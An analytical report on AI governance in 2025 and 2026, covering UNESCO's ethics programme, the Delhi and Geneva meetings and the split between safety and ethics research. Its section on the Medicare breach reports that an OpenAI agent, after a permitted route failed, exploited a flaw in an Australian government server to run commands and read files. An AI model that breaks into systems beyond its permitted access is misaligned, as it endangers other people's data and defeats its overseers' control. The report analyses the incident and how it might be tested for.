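Governments kept working on severe risks after Paris, but the two best-known AI safety institutes narrowed their stated purpose. Three days after the summit closed, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

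The American institute went further, dropping AI fairness in March 2025 from the work it expected of outside research partners and asking them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to prioritize risks involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons.

Neither body had ever focused mainly on bias. The British institute continued some research on everyday effects, so its public statements probably changed more than its research did. Still, the two agendas were diverging, as the summits now covered inclusion but not severe risk, and the institutes, which worked on severe risk, paid even less attention to rights than before.

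### How UNESCO assesses countries and systems

The detailed work on rights therefore fell largely to bodies such as UNESCO, which has two main instruments for it. The readiness assessment examines a whole country. Its purpose is to help a government find its strengths and weaknesses and write a national AI strategy, as The Reporter Asia's *UNESCO Taps Thailand to Host Global Summit Shaping AI Ethics* describes it. It usually goes like this:

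1. A government agrees to take part, and local experts carry out the assessment with UNESCO's support.
2. The experts answer a long questionnaire on the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some questions need a yes or no, such as whether the country has a data protection law. Others need figures, such as the share of the population that is online.
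3. They discuss the findings with officials, companies, universities and civil society groups.
4. They write a country report with recommendations, which the government is free to adopt or ignore.

An ethical impact assessment examines one AI system, such as software a ministry wants to buy to rank applications for housing benefit. Officials first describe the software's purpose and who it will affect, and consider whether a simpler method would work. They then work through the Recommendation's principles. They might ask whether the training data contain enough rural applicants (fairness), whether someone who is refused can get an explanation (transparency) and who is responsible for a wrong decision (responsibility). They plan a remedy for each problem, though they may also decide not to buy the software. If they do buy it, they return to these questions once it is in use.

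An official who follows the procedure carefully could discover that the software is unfair to rural applicants, but would have little way to find out whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Chile was among the first countries to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment. In May 2024 its government presented an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill that would sort AI systems by risk and ban the most dangerous uses. The order of events fits UNESCO's view that its assessments lead to reform. But the bill also resembles the European Union's AI Act, which was nearing final adoption, and Chile might have written something similar without UNESCO's help.

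### Azoulay's figures in Bangkok

Azoulay gave her fullest account of this work on 25 June 2025 in Bangkok, where she opened UNESCO's third Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. She said that more than 70 countries were applying the readiness assessment, including seven of ASEAN's ten members, and that UNESCO had trained over 8,000 judges and legal professionals on the ethical problems AI raises. These figures come from The Nation (Thailand)'s *UNESCO chief praises Thailand as cultural hub embracing ethical AI balance* (2025).

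The number of countries had grown quickly from the 58 that Azoulay gave in October 2024, of which 22 were in Africa and 10 were small island states. For an organisation without enforcement powers, interest from more than a third of its members is an achievement.

These figures measure activity, however. The countries counted as "applying" the assessment include some that have only started, and a finished report may change nothing. The training figure counts everyone who attended, whether or not the training changed how they decided cases. To know whether the programme prevents harm, UNESCO would need to count outcomes such as discriminatory systems that governments withdrew after an assessment, or people who won compensation because a judge understood how an algorithm had treated them. It would then have to compare the results with those of similar countries that did not take part. AI safety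 institutes have a similar problem, since the number of models they test does not show how many attacks they prevent.

In Bangkok, Azoulay stressed the danger that AI would widen the gap between those able to benefit from it and those left behind. Neither The Nation (Thailand) nor The Reporter Asia reports any remark by her about catastrophic risk. She also used the title of the Paris session to describe UNESCO's mission, "to prepare the world for AI" and AI for the world.

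UNESCO launched two networks at the forum, one for the national authorities that supervise AI and one for civil society and academia, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. The regulators' network gives its members no new legal powers, but it could help a small country's AI authority, whose handful of staff can ask colleagues elsewhere how they dealt with the same product.

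### Objections from people who share UNESCO's values

People who agree with the whole Recommendation can still doubt that UNESCO's methods will put it into practice, especially at companies. In February 2024, at an earlier forum in Kranj, Slovenia, eight companies and industry bodies agreed to apply the Recommendation. They included Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo and Mastercard, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

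The signatories of the Kranj agreement promised to look for harmful effects of their AI, to prevent or remedy them, and to test systems before release. The agreement also called for ways to assess risks after release. UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, says the agreement "compels" companies to play their part in guaranteeing human rights, but it names no inspector and no penalty. A year earlier, in its reply to the pause letter, UNESCO had argued that industry self-regulation was not enough. The agreement is hard to distinguish from self-regulation, and in one respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, whose signatories promised to halt a model if they could not make it safe enough.

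UNESCO's closeness to large firms is a related worry. Microsoft and the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica co-chaired its Business Council for Ethics of AI. UNESCO gave the council a role in designing the ethical impact assessment and developing regional regulations. Microsoft sells AI to governments, so it was helping to shape a test that governments might use to decide whether to buy its products. A public authority would normally try to avoid such a conflict of interest, although the conflict does not prove that Microsoft weakened the test.

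UNESCO answered in the same release that governments and companies must work together if AI is to serve everyone, and that the council strengthens technical skills. This argument has some merit, because the companies know how their systems work and most ministries do not. That is a good reason to consult the companies, but a weaker reason to let them lead the council. The civil society network partly offsets their influence, though it came at least sixteen months after the council.

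UNESCO's position is that states are responsible for enforcement. Azoulay told the Executive Board in 2024 that AI needed a suitable ethical framework that was actually applied, and UNESCO tries to help governments apply it through the assessments, the training of judges and the regulators' network. The position fairly reflects what a UN agency can do, but relying on states leaves people unprotected when their own government misuses AI, a weakness Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond pointed to in 2019.

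### The American withdrawal and the end of Azoulay's term

In July 2025, two years after rejoining UNESCO, the United States announced that it would leave again. The State Department objected to Palestine's membership, UNESCO's work on the UN development goals and what it considered divisive social causes. The United States had announced an earlier departure in October 2017, over what it saw as anti-Israel bias, in the same week that UNESCO's board chose Azoulay (Euronews, *Former French culture minister is chosen as candidate to head UNESCO*, 2017).

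Azoulay said that she deeply regretted the decision but had expected it, and that UNESCO had prepared. She argued that the American reasons were the same as seven years before, although the situation had changed a great deal. The withdrawal is due to take effect at the end of December 2026 and will cost UNESCO roughly 8% of its budget. For AI policy, the lost money may matter less than having the country with the leading AI companies once more outside the organisation responsible for the Recommendation.

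In October 2025 the Executive Board voted for Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, as the next Director-General, and the United States abstained, To Vima reported. The General Conference, meeting in Samarkand, confirmed him with 172 of 174 votes, according to Smedley (2025), and he took over from Azoulay on 15 November.

Azoulay now chairs the Fondation La France s'engage, which supports social innovation, and the Académie des beaux-arts elected her a member in June 2026 (Faouzi, *Former UNESCO Chief Audrey Azoulay Elected to France's Académie des Beaux-Arts*, 2026). Her management of UNESCO is again in dispute. *Audit of French national Azoulay's tenure at UNESCO causes unease in Paris* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that a South African audit critical of her leadership led to a confrontation between France and the Qatari chair of the Executive Board.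 She does not appear to have made any public statement about AI since leaving office.

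## Delhi, Geneva and the overlap between the agendas, 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, three months after Azoulay left office. It was the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

### What governments agreed in Delhi

Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists China, the United States and Britain among the endorsers, although the last two had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier.

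Most of the declaration's seven pillars concern spreading the benefits of AI, through access to AI resources, skills, science, economic growth and social empowerment. *AI Impact Summit 2026 Champions Global Cooperation for Humanity's Benefit* (2026) reports that, on inclusion, the signatories supported a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a voluntary Global AI Impact Commons for sharing innovations. The pillar on secure and trusted AI is closest to frontier safety, but its heading is broad enough to cover both fraud filters and tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons. Ministers at Seoul had been more specific, naming the two kinds of model that worried them most. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the whole text as voluntary principles.

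Neither camp got everything it wanted, judging by the complaints that followed the Paris summit. Safety researchers had objected that nobody in Paris questioned companies about the commitments they made at Seoul, and a new set of voluntary principles does not fix that. The promises on access were a gain for people who share Azoulay's priorities, but the signatories also stressed respect for national sovereignty, which a government can cite to defend using AI to mistreat its own citizens.

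The Delhi declaration's emphasis on sovereignty and growth may have made it easier for Washington to accept. Its voluntary status alone does not explain the American and British signatures, because the Paris Statement was not binding either.

### Guterres's four priorities in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union coordinating the joint secretariat. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, nearly six times as many as at Bletchley, although António Guterres told the opening session that 193 were taking part.

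Guterres named four priorities in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*. The table compares them with what Azoulay and UNESCO had worked on and what the safety institutes do.

| Priority | What Guterres asked for | Azoulay and UNESCO | Safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods to evaluate risks, and safety testing for any AI that children can reach | A call in the Recommendation for "measurable, testable levels of safety", without methods | Capability evaluations and tests of safeguards |
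| Red lines | No discrimination or loss of dignity; people must decide in justice, healthcare and policing | Close match: "final human determination", and no social scoring or mass surveillance | Little; their work concerns what a model can do |
| Capacity | A network of training centres and a Global Fund for skills, data and computing power | Close match: readiness assessments and training for judges | A promise of joint research with developing countries at Seoul |
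| Transparency | Disclosure of AI's carbon, water and land use, and renewable power for data centres by 2030 | A flourishing environment is one of the Recommendation's four values | None |

Azoulay's programme fits three of the four priorities better than the institutes' work does. But Guterres put safety first and asked for common baselines for frontier systems, which UNESCO cannot provide because it lacks people who can test those systems. He also described AI as more independent than Azoulay had in her 2019 lecture. He argued that existing institutions can govern machines that follow commands but are not ready for "machines that decide".

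His red lines are mostly rules about how people may use AI. Safety researchers often use the term for things a model must never be able or inclined to do, such as copying itself without permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by scientists and public figures in September 2025, covered both. It asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples included mass surveillance and social scoring, which were already in the Recommendation, as well as self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction.

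### What the two scientific reports cover

Delegates in Geneva also received the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, come from different sides of the debate. Ressa is a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner known for her work on disinformation.

The panel addressed both kinds of risk. It warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that the panel also warned that countries will not share the benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and cooperation. Guterres summed up the science in three warnings: the speed of AI and its growing independence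 from human oversight, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the loss of shared truth. The first is closest to the safety institutes' concerns, and the other two are closest to Azoulay's.

The panel's two main warnings support conflicting policies. Governments have a case for slowing the spread of the strongest models if safeguards are falling behind, but for speeding it up if poorer countries are missing out. The 59-page report is preliminary, and the next one will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded.

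The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, is broader than its Bletchley origins suggest. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which includes effects on society as a whole. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes, so readers must decide which risks deserve money first.

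Companies' own rules are narrower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used the report to compare the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. The two exceptions were NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

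Roytburg and Miller (2025) wrote in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that official reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's Recommendation offers few technical solutions and does not engage with long-term catastrophic risks. Their criticism of UNESCO is mostly fair, because the Recommendation has only one sentence about the distant future. Their criticism of the safety reports is too strong, since the 2025 report they cited had a section on bias.

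### The Medicare breach under both frameworks

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct the breach that followed.

1. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed.
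2. It turned to a public website for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password.
3. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.
4. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
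5. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, saw the message the next day, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had also written files to a server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's published account left this out. But OpenAI's email to the agency does mention a test file, so Albanese was right about at least one file.

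UNESCO's ethical impact assessment would have been hard to start, because it suits a public body that is choosing an AI system, and Services Australia had not chosen this one or known that it existed. OpenAI would have had to do the assessment itself while it was still developing the agent. If it had, its staff would have asked what the agent was for, whether the task justified running it without the usual safeguards, whose privacy it might affect, and who would answer for a mistake. A careful assessor might also have set a deadline for telling anyone affected, which would have prevented much of the delay.

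The assessment would probably have missed the break-in itself. An assessor starts from a system's intended purpose, and research on health spending sounds harmless. Nothing about that purpose suggests that the agent would look for a security flaw after failing to get what it needed.

Testers could have run a capability evaluation by giving the agent a practice server with a deliberate flaw and counting how often it got in. If it had succeeded in six attempts out of ten, OpenAI would have known that it needed to keep the agent away from other people's computers. But this kind of test measures what an agent can do when someone asks it to hack, and in June nobody had asked. To catch unrequested hacking, testers would have to give the agent an ordinary task, block the permitted route, and see whether it took a forbidden one. Even a good result on that test would not show whose data were at stake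 or how quickly OpenAI should tell the Australian government.

Timing was a problem for both methods. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the unauthorised access happened "during internal training and evaluation". Tests scheduled just before a model's release would therefore have come too late, and testing itself can be dangerous if an agent has access to the open internet.

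The breach also bears on Azoulay's claim that an AI is only the project it serves. Hacking a government website was not part of anyone's project, which supports those who worry about loss of control. But Azoulay had added that an AI works under conditions its programmers set, and people at OpenAI did choose to run the agent without the usual safeguards. That choice made the breach possible, but it does not explain why the agent broke in.

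In November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations from a government review. Officials are to consider requiring misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents to be reported within a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no reporting rule or start date. Officials are also to look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The reporting proposal would give safety researchers a record of how agents misbehave outside the laboratory. The offence fits UNESCO's principle that it should always be possible to hold a person or legal entity responsible. People concerned only with privacy or only with loss of control could support both proposals.

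### The case that the agendas share causes and remedies

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the most ambitious argument for joining the agendas. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The usual account is "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent system brings about the catastrophe in one overwhelming event. The alternative is "accumulative", and works like this:

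1. AI causes many smaller harms, of the kind people usually call ethical or social risks.
2. These harms interact and weaken the institutions that help a society recover from shocks.
3. At some point the damage passes a critical threshold.
4. A further shock, which the society could once have survived, then causes a collapse it cannot reverse.

Disinformation might leave people unwilling to believe official warnings, for instance, while automation weakens the economy and insecure AI systems leave the power grid open to attack. A cyberattack on the grid would then do far more damage than one ten years earlier. If this is right, some of UNESCO's work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and it matters somewhat less which is put first.

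The argument depends on the second and third steps. Harms have to build up faster than societies can repair them through courts, elections and new laws. Some present harms also don't fit the argument. Disinformation and mass surveillance plausibly weaken institutions, but a hiring tool that marks down women could stay in use for decades without bringing a country closer to collapse. A supporter of the Recommendation would object to that tool anyway, because it violates women's rights. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about some present harms, but it cannot replace the rights-based case for dealing with the rest.

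The case for shared remedies is more modest and easier to defend. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, both want to understand systems that are now opaque. Both fields also need reliable ways for people to supervise complex systems. They propose joint benchmarks that would require a model to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly.

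There is already a practical reason for such a benchmark. Silva cites studies finding that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training models to behave well, harm speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but it also blocks 12 of 100 harmless requests in African American English and only 3 of 100 in standard English. It would do well on an ordinary safety test but fail the joint benchmark, and its developers would know both results before releasing it.

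### Evidence that the two fields remain apart

Roytburg and Miller measured how much the safety and ethics fields work together, using papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped who had written papers with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. When they looked at each field separately, the share was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

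These figures show a real separation, but probably one less drastic than the "schism" the two researchers describe. The researchers limited the network to people with at least two papers, and 51% of those people had a mixed record, a label that required only one keyword from the other field. The headline figure therefore reflects the specialists more than the network as a whole.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration arises because a few people write papers with a great many others, and it would appear however one divided the field. It is therefore weak evidence that the connection between safety and ethics in particular is fragile.

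Only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when labels were assigned at random, which is a better sign of separation. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less connected, at 15.0%. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (6.0%). Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. From this and related results, Silva argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely.

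The gap is partly due to Silva's definitions, which did not count catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people and classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. The count of papers mentioning race is stronger evidence because it includes any mention, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers had one. As for severity, an engineered pandemic would kill people of every race, and probably more of them in places with poor healthcare, so being concerned about catastrophe does not in itself mean valuing some people's lives above others'.

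Silva also found that only 28 of the safety side's papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. Most of the papers were about interpretability, attacks on models and training methods. Some of that work may help prevent a catastrophe indirectly, and laboratories and government institutes publish much of their research outside these conferences. But the growth in academic papers labelled "AI safety" does not mean that research on the worst dangers has grown at the same rate.

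### Where the agendas still conflict

The most ordinary conflict between the two agendas is over money and expertise. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. A Global Fund would ease the shortage, but its board would still have to choose between training people to test frontier models and training them to check software used to decide who gets medical treatment.

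The two agendas are harder to reconcile on access, because measures that advance one can undermine the other. Azoulay wanted Africa to help develop AI as well as benefit from it, and the Delhi signatories backed wider diffusion. Open models help with both, since a university in Nairobi can adapt one to Swahili without an American company's permission. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. A sensible compromise would be to share data, computing power and most models freely, and hold back only models that exceed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Countries with no frontier developers could reasonably ask for a say in setting that threshold, because companies could also use it to keep out competitors.

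Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the Geneva meeting a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are shrinking. The meeting's broad participation shaped its agenda. The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary, as CADE lists them, were divides between countries, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation, which is much closer to Azoulay's list than to Bletchley's. A small group of states with safety institutes would probably move faster, but membership has limits too. Australia had a safety institute and still learned about the Medicare breach three months late, because the agent belonged to a foreign company with no legal duty to report it.
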